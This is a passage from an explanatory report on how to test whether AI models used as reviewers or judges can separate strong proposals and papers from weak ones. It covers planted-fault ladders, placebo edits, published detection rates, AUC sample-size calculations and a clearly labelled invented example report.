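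Adding reviewers averages out personal views, but each extra reviewer helps less than the last and adds a lot of work. Reviewing a tenth of the papers twice increased the conference's workload by about 10%. Adding reviewers also can't remove a bias that they all share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

### Outcomes and objective checks

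Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

That conclusion depends on how well citations measure quality. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable, and acceptance at a famous conference may itself bring readers. The comparison also leaves out nearly half of the 1,264 rejected papers, and the missing ones were probably weaker than the rest. A funder has an even bigger gap in its records, because it never learns how the proposals it rejected would have turned out.

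Objective checks avoid both the waiting and the differences of opinion, but they cover much less. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a tool that recalculates a paper's numbers from the raw data. They tested it on 300 numbers that AI agents had added or changed while revising papers. People recalculated 122 of these by hand and found 16 errors, of which the tool had caught 14. Both misses came from a calculation that didn't quite match what the sentence described. The tool also flagged 24 of the 193 numbers that two AI audits had passed, and at least two of those flags were correct. Like a test suite for code, such a tool can check whether the numbers are right but not whether the research was worth doing.

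### Building a quality ladder

A tester can take one proposal, such as a plan to study whether text-message reminders reduce missed clinic appointments, and make it worse in known steps. The tester then knows how the versions rank without having to judge which of two different proposals is better.

1. **The original.** A small pilot suggests that missed appointments may fall from 20% to 15%. The team will assign patients at random to get reminders or not, with 900 in each group. This gives it about an 80% chance of detecting such a fall.
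2. **An unsupported claim.** The proposal now states that the pilot proved reminders work at every clinic.
3. **A wrong calculation as well.** The proposal now says that 90 patients in each group are enough for an 80% chance. The real chance is about 14%.
4. **A design that can't answer the question as well.** Patients now choose whether to get reminders. People who sign up may be more likely to attend anyway, so even a huge difference wouldn't show that the reminders worked.

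Each version keeps the faults of the one before it, so the order is clear even if experts disagree about whether an unsupported claim is worse than a wrong calculation. The four versions make six pairs. A judge that scores them 8, 7, 7 and 4 gets five pairs right and ties one. Counting the tie as half, its accuracy is 92%.

The tester has to carry each change through the whole proposal. If the methods section describes volunteers but the summary still mentions random assignment, a judge could spot the contradiction without understanding why random assignment matters. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of errors planted in 623 papers, allows for this by letting a model edit several passages to plant one error. It also targets each paper's main claims, so that the errors matter to the argument.

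It also helps to make versions with only one fault, because they show which faults affect the judge's scores. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) did this with essays, changing "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give" to worsen the grammar and to "Three tuors will be given" to worsen the spelling. If the grammar edit also lowers the spelling score, the judge probably has a halo effect.

People need to check the edits, because many go wrong. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 errors that a model had planted and automatic checks had passed. They considered 33 valid, two not errors at all, and five unclear. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) had a model delete the evidence for one of a paper's claims. One of the researchers judged six of 20 deletions invalid, though all 20 had passed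 automatic checks. All six left other flaws in the paper, such as an empty heading or a count of experiments that no longer matched. A judge could lower its score because of these flaws without noticing that the evidence was gone.

### Placebo edits and polished weak work

A lower score for a damaged version doesn't prove that the judge detected the damage, because any change to the text might have lowered it. To check, a tester can also score a placebo edit, which changes about as much text without changing the quality. For the clinic proposal, this could mean replacing "missed appointments" with "non-attendance" and reordering a few clauses. If the judge can detect the faults, its score should change much more for the damaged versions than for the placebos.

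Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used this design on 133 papers. They damaged the logic in 391 versions, for example by inflating a conclusion beyond the results, and made only neutral changes in 540 others, such as British spelling, passive sentences or a different layout. None of the twelve review systems they tested reacted significantly more to the damage than to the neutral edits in score, tone or how much they discussed soundness. The test did distinguish an artificial reviewer programmed to mention each flaw and lower its score, so it could have detected a good reviewer. The systems used older models such as GPT-4.1, and some of the harmful edits were small.

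Whether an edit is a placebo depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. Dycke and Gurevych counted minor spelling and grammar mistakes as neutral, which is reasonable when judging a paper's logic but would be wrong when judging a school essay. If a harmful edit removes text, the placebo should remove a similar amount. Yang and Wang matched each deletion of evidence with a deletion of background text that differed in length by at most 20%, though they note that losing background may also make a paper slightly worse.

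The opposite test is to improve the writing and leave the faults in place. Version 4 of the clinic proposal should still rank below the plain original after a skilled editor has polished it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) had models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each of the three reviewer models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised more scores than it lowered. Some rewrites changed more than style, so part of the increase may have been deserved.

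Models seem to have difficulty polishing a whole paper without changing its claims. In a pilot, Yang and Wang generated 28 whole-paper rewrites, and none passed their checks. Some dropped hedges or presented planned work as finished. When the model rewrote one paragraph at a time, 70.5% of the edits passed. A tester should therefore polish a paper in small pieces and compare each one with the original.

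### How many planted errors models catch

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most careful tests of planted errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 new papers and also had each system review clean copies to count false alarms. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant, and concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) set the task of finding 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen and colleagues covered eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one checker on published AI papers.

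| Study | Share of planted errors caught, worst to best system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 1–71% | 1–9% of objections to clean papers, leaving out two small models |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 2–81% | 3.5–23%, leaving out the same two |
| Litvak, psychology | 30–71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 12–72% | Not measured |
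| *To Err Is Human*, AI papers | 60% (one system) | 17% of the mistakes it reported |

The best systems notice much more than those that Dycke and Gurevych tested, although they were tested on different errors. Detection rates also depend heavily on the prompt, not just the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked for a referee's report, and 37% when they gave it long, detailed instructions.

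The false-alarm rates look low, but they vary by type of error. Objections to the mathematics of clean papers were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A panel of models made most of the rulings on whether objections were wrong, with computer checks for mathematics and numbers. The only human check covered detections in one paper, not false alarms.

A high detection rate can be meaningless if the test doesn't also include clean copies. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether published articles contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, so it would have flagged nearly every paper in a test that included only faulty ones.

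Omissions are especially hard to catch, so a good ladder should include one. Litvak found the first set of planted errors too easy and made harder ones by deleting information. Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged its absence.

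Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee a lower score. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews by Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but average scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, two reviews of the same unchanged paper typically differed by more than that. A small penalty may be fair if the true values are still in the tables. But removing the experiments section and all the tables lowered scores by only about 6 points with Opus, 2.5 with Sonnet and nothing with Haiku, which is harder to defend.

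### Are planted faults too easy?

A planted error often clashes with the correct text around it, but an author who makes a real mistake usually believes it and builds the rest of the paper on it. Nguyen and colleagues add that models may plant the kinds of error that other models spot easily. The hardware code study described earlier supports this objection, since its models missed about three times as many real bugs as planted ones.

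Natural errors are not always harder to find, though. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 errors in proofs and equations from SPOT, a collection of papers with mistakes that later led to corrections or retractions. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them, and Google's tool, which uses many calls, found 90%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for sound papers. The tool can also search the web, so it could in principle have found a notice about the error. Planted errors avoid this problem because nobody can look them up online, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out.

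Collections of natural errors have their own bias, since they contain only errors that someone found, and the subtlest errors are probably still in the literature. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 papers that authors had withdrawn over serious problems, but kept only 1,225, mainly because many authors hadn't clearly said what was wrong.

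A test needs both natural and planted faults because they measure different things. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them. That showed how often the checker's reports were correct, but not how much it had missed, because nobody knew how many mistakes those papers contained. To measure that, the study planted 90 mistakes, and the checker caught 60% of them. If a judge does well on planted faults and badly on natural ones, the planted faults were probably too easy or of the wrong kind.

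### Ordinary work and new work

A ladder shows whether a judge can rank versions of one proposal, but a funder has to choose between different proposals. The test set therefore also needs separate pieces of work with expert or outcome labels, covering the range of work the judge will be used on. Labels are most certain for the best and worst work, so testers are often tempted to compare only those. Nguyen and colleagues compared groups such as the most cited papers and rejected papers that were never published. Their best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. That is a good result, but it is little evidence of how well the system would separate two ordinary papers near the cutoff.

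Labels for borderline work are noisier, so each piece needs more reviewers. A tester can start ladders from ordinary and borderline proposals as well as excellent ones, because a judge might notice a wrong calculation in an otherwise flawless proposal but miss it among several natural weaknesses.

Finally, the judge must not have seen the work before. A model that was trained on a paper may have memorised its reputation, or the correct value of a number that the tester has changed. Nguyen and colleagues used papers from 2021 and 2022 so that citations had time to build up, and their models may have recognised some of the famous ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared on a single day in each field, after the training cutoff of every model they tested. A public test set also stops meeting this requirement once new models train on it. Litvak published all 100 errors anyway, reasoning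 that anyone can repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

New work has no citations or results, so a tester can't rank it by outcome yet. The tester can have the model score new proposals now, store the scores with the date and exact model version, and compare them with the outcomes when they arrive.

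## How should a test of separation be run and reported?

A small team with trustworthy labels and a few quality ladders can test a judge in a few weeks. The protocol proposed here combines methods from many studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

Suppose a foundation funds about half of the proposals it receives. It wants a model to reject the weakest quarter so that its reviewers have less to read, and it plans to send the model's comments to applicants.

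### Setting the pass level in advance

The team first writes down the decision that the feedback will inform, because that determines what to measure. Rejecting the weakest quarter of the proposals depends on how they are ranked, so AUC is a suitable measure.

The pass level should depend on how serious mistakes would be. Suppose half of the proposals are strong, the scores of strong and weak proposals follow bell curves of equal width, and the foundation rejects the lowest-scoring quarter.

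| AUC | Share of rejected proposals that are strong |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 0.85 | 11% |

If the foundation can accept at most one wrong rejection in three, it needs an AUC above 0.65. The whole 95% confidence interval should be above 0.65, since a weak judge can get a high AUC estimate by luck. The team records this rule before scoring anything and finalizes the prompt on proposals that are not in the test.

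The test set contains 200 past proposals, 50 from each quarter of the reviewers' ranking. If three reviewers scored each proposal, the team can rank the proposals by the average of two scores and hold out the third as a human baseline for the judge. The team also needs a trivial baseline, such as each proposal's word count. If word count separates strong proposals from weak ones as well as the judge does, the foundation doesn't need the judge.

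### Scoring in separate sessions

The judge scores every proposal five times, and the team uses the average. Each score comes from a new session, so the judge can't compare a proposal with earlier ones. The team keeps the model version and settings fixed and records them.

*Reliability without Validity* recommends at least three runs with caching turned off. Caching saves an answer and returns it when the same request comes in again, so apparent repeats could be copies of one answer. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal whether the model prefers one position, so a team that uses pairwise judging also has to present each pair in both orders.

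Scoring 200 proposals five times each takes 1,000 requests, which is manageable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people and two model judges rated 300 answers, and each judge scored every answer three times.

### Test 1: separating known groups

The team calculates an AUC each for the judge, the third reviewer and word count, to measure how well they separate the upper half of the reviewers' ranking from the lower half. It then repeats the calculation for the top quarter against the bottom quarter, and for the two middle quarters against each other, which are on either side of the funding cutoff.

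The judge fails if the lower end of its interval for the two halves is 0.65 or less, or if it doesn't clearly beat word count. A judge that fails might still be good enough, but the test hasn't shown that it is. If neither the judge nor the third reviewer can separate the middle quarters, the labels there may be too noisy for any judge to do well, which could help explain the failure.

### Test 2: ordering the ladders

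The team builds 40 ladders like the clinic example, each with an original, three increasingly faulty versions and a placebo edit. The judge scores every version in a separate session. For each ladder, the team calculates the share of the six pairs among the original and faulty versions that the judge orders correctly, counting ties as half. It then averages the 40 shares.

A judge that detects nothing will score about 50%. A judge that detects only the worst fault will get three pairs right and tie the other three, which gives 75%. To pass, a judge's whole interval should therefore be above 75%, and the placebo edits should lower its scores less than the faults do. The team should report each step of the ladder separately, because a good average can hide a fault that the judge never detects.

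### Test 3: reading the comments blind

A judge's scores can separate proposals even if its comments don't, so in the third test readers see only the comments. The team pairs each proposal in the top quarter with one in the bottom quarter, and each proposal just above the cutoff with one just below it, matching topics where possible. This gives 50 pairs of each kind. The team removes scores, names and explicit verdicts such as "fund this" from the comments.

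Three people who haven't seen the proposals read both sets of comments and guess which proposal the reviewers ranked higher. The majority guess counts. Three other people do the same with the third reviewer's comments. At three minutes a pair, the whole test takes about 30 hours of reading.

The judge's comments fail the test if the readers do no better than chance. For the 95% interval to exclude 50%, the readers' majority guess must be right on at least 32 of 50 pairs, or 60 of 100.

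Human comments may not separate strong work from weak work very well either. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) predicted ICLR decisions from human reviews with at best 91% accuracy using the ratings and 81% using the text. Predicting rejection for every paper would have been right about 68% of the time, so the text helped less than the 81% suggests. Reviews of rejected papers still contained more positive words than negative ones, which could mislead someone who read only one review. Showing readers two sets of comments from the same source reduces this problem, because both are likely to be polite.

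Comments can also be specific to a piece of work without revealing how good it is. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews of papers in Nature journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points matched those of an individual reviewer. When the researchers swapped GPT-4's comments between papers in the same journal and category, only 0.4% matched. The comments were therefore specific to each paper, but they could have been just as favourable to weak papers as to strong ones.

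### How many pieces are enough?

The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates how precise an AUC will be. With S strong pieces, W weak pieces and an expected AUC of A,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (S − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (S × W)

Q₁ is the chance that two random strong pieces both outscore the same weak piece, and Q₂ is the chance that one strong piece outscores two random weak pieces. The usual approximations are Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

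If A is 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 50 pieces in each group,

variance = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804) / 2,500 = 0.00239

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.049, and the 95% interval is ±1.96 times that, or about ±0.10. With 200 pieces in each group, the interval is about ±0.05. Halving the interval takes about four times as many pieces. The foundation's 100 pieces in each half would give about ±0.07.

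Q₁ and Q₂ are in the formula because many pairs share a piece, so the pairs are not independent. Fifty strong and 50 weak pieces make 2,500 pairs, and one badly misjudged piece affects 50 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of only ±0.02, which is too narrow.

The size of the smaller group limits the precision of the AUC estimate. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used the formula to plan for 41 patients in one group and 152 in the other. At an AUC of 0.75, the expected interval was about ±0.09. Two groups of 50 would give an interval almost as narrow with about half as many patients.

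Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018) note in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that the original formula assumes no ties and tends to underestimate the variance. Their correction replaces S × W with (S − 1)(W − 1), which barely changes the intervals above. The formula is good enough for planning, but the final interval needs a different method if the judge often gives tied scores.

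Comparing two judges can take many more pieces. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two AUCs. When one AUC is 0.80, each group needs 36 to 142 pieces if the other is 0.90, and 909 to 3,709 if it is 0.82. The smaller numbers apply to scores that are finely graded and strongly correlated. A small team can hope to show that a judge is much better than word count, but has little chance of showing which of two nearly equal judges is better.

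### Repeated scores are not extra pieces

Scoring 100 proposals five times produces 500 scores but covers only 100 proposals. If the team entered the scores in the formula as 250 strong and 250 weak pieces, the interval would shrink from ±0.10 to ±0.04. This would overstate the precision, because the extra scores don't show how the judge would treat other proposals.

Versions of one proposal aren't independent either, because they share a topic and most of their text. A judge's mistake about the topic may lead it to misjudge all of them, so 40 ladders with four versions each should count as 40 results, not 160.

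The team can calculate suitable intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples of proposals:

1. Draw 100 proposals at random from the upper half and 100 from the lower half, allowing the same proposal to come up more than once.
2. Use the average of each proposal's five scores.
3. Calculate the AUC.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

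For the ladder test, the team draws whole ladders, keeping all versions of a proposal together. To compare the judge with word count, the team calculates both AUCs for each draw and finds the interval for the difference between them.

### Testing whether feedback improves revisions

Applicants may improve their proposals after reading the judge's comments because they had a second try, or because the comments contained advice that suits almost any proposal. To test for this, the team can compare revisions based on the judge's feedback with revisions based on feedback meant for another proposal.

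The team takes 100 drafts and has each one revised twice, once with its own feedback and once with feedback on another draft written for the same call. It removes quotations and other details from the feedback that would reveal the mismatch. Raters who don't know which feedback produced which revision then choose the better of the two. The judge fails if raters prefer the revision with matched feedback in fewer than 60 of the 100 pairs. The team also has each draft revised without feedback to measure how much a second try helps.

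*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) shows how to compare the revisions. GPT-5.1 wrote eight pieces of feedback on each quality of an essay, such as its organisation. Small models trained for the purpose chose the best and worst feedback by how specific, helpful and valid it was. Another small model then revised the essay using the best feedback and, separately, the worst. Three education experts compared 300 pairs of revised essays and preferred the essay revised with the better feedback 70.3% of the time. After two rounds of training, the experts' agreement on a set of 30 pairs was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

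The result shows that some feedback is more useful than other feedback on the same essay, but not whether the feedback fitted that essay better than it would have fitted another, because the test never paired an essay with feedback written for a different one. GPT-5.1 also saw the human scores when it wrote the feedback, so it didn't have to judge the essays' quality itself. The reviser, at 1.5 billion parameters, was very small for a language model and may use feedback differently from a student. All the essays were in English.

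Earlier experiments suggest why both comparisons matter. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), models revised their answers in a lie-detection task, and shuffling the feedback between cases made the revised answers clearly worse. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested small code models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had failed. The models solved 26 when they saw their failed code and facts about the failure, and 11 when generic advice replaced the facts. But they solved just as many by starting again with no feedback and the same number of attempts as they did with the facts.

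The team should also decide in advance how large an improvement would be useful. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) set this threshold at 2 percentage points before comparing real feedback with a scrambled version. For one model, real feedback was ahead by 1.99 points, with an interval of 0.08 to 3.88. The interval excludes zero but includes differences below the threshold, so they treat the question as unresolved.

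Testing feedback on people takes a larger sample, because a person can't revise the same draft twice without remembering the first attempt. The team therefore has to randomly assign each writer to matched or mismatched feedback. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites a trial in which model feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the team needs about 435 writers in each group. Writers who receive mismatched feedback should get their matched feedback afterwards.

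Random assignment is worth the effort because it helps show whether feedback caused a difference in results. *It's Complicated* (2026) compared students in a programming course without random assignment. It found that feedback was linked to better results on some measures and worse results on others, but couldn't identify the cause. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) randomly assigned 354 economics students to feedback from teaching assistants with or without AI suggestions. Students revised better when their assistants had the suggestions, but the study didn't test feedback written for a different essay, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from advice specific to each essay.

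Human judges should compare the revisions, or at least a sample large enough to check a model judge's choices. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that feedback led to more content changes, while the model judge comparing the revisions favoured style changes.

### A one-page report

The foundation's report could look like this. **All the details and results are invented.**

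| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Reject the lowest-scoring quarter of proposals without human review |
| Judge | Model X, version 2.1, prompt 4, scores from 1 to 10, average of five sessions |
| Test set | 200 past proposals, 50 from each quarter of the ranking, and 40 ladders |
| Labels | Average of two reviewers, with a third reviewer for comparison |
| Date of pass levels | 1 March, before any scoring |
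| The 50 lowest-scoring proposals | 25 from the bottom quarter, 11 from just below the cutoff, 11 from just above it and 3 from the top quarter |
| Placebo edits | Lowered scores by 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the most damaged versions |
| Main weakness | Preferred the original to the version with an unsupported claim in only 55% of ladders, counting ties as half |

| Test (invented results) | Judge, with 95% interval | Third reviewer | Word count | Interval must be above | Result |
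|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, upper half and lower half | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Fail |
| AUC, top quarter and bottom quarter | 0.86 (0.79–0.93) | 0.90 | 0.61 | No level set | |
| AUC, just above and just below the cutoff | 0.52 (0.41–0.63) | 0.62 | 0.49 | No level set | |
| Ladder pairs in the right order | 84% (78–90%) | | | 75% | Pass |
| Blind reading, top and bottom quarters | 70% (57–83%) | 78% | | 50% | Pass |
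| Blind reading, around the cutoff | 52% (38–66%) | 58% | | 50% | Fail |
| Raters preferred revision with matched feedback | 58% (48–68%) | | | 50% | Fail |

### Interpreting a mixed result

This judge separates the best proposals from the worst (AUC 0.86) almost as well as the third reviewer does, but there is no sign that it can separate proposals near the cutoff (AUC 0.52). The overall AUC of 0.70 combines these two results. A report that gave only one of the two would make the judge seem either ready to use or useless.

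The foundation should not let this judge reject proposals automatically. Of the 50 that it would have rejected, reviewers had ranked 14 in the upper half. But only three of those were in the top quarter, so the foundation could have one person instead of three read the lowest-scoring proposals, and spend the time saved on the rest. It should keep checking for unsupported claims itself, since the judge mostly missed them.

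The result near the cutoff is uncertain because the interval reaches 0.63, so the judge could be as good there as the third reviewer, who scored 0.62. With 200 proposals on each side of the cutoff, the interval would narrow to about ±0.06. The labels are also least reliable near the cutoff. In Wen's data, predictions of ICLR decisions were right only about half the time for papers with borderline, conflicting ratings.

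The comments have a similar weakness. They help readers tell very good proposals from very bad ones, but the revision test didn't show that applicants would benefit more from feedback on their own proposals than from feedback on someone else's. Before sending the comments out, the foundation could compare them with a standard checklist, which would be cheaper and might help just as much.

### When to repeat the test

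The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the rubric or the scale. A new model version can shift scores a lot, as it did with the Brazilian essays, and a new prompt can change the order of the proposals.

A judge also needs a new test for each different kind of work. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges in agreement with human preferences between chatbot answers, but second to last on questions with objectively correct answers. A judge that passes a test on medical proposals may therefore fail one on history proposals.

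Providers can update a hosted model without announcing it. The team can check for such changes by scoring a fixed set of past proposals every month. If the scores change by more than they normally vary when the judge scores the same proposal repeatedly, the team should run the full test again. It should also replace some of the test proposals with recent ones each year, since applicants may learn what the judge rewards and write for it.
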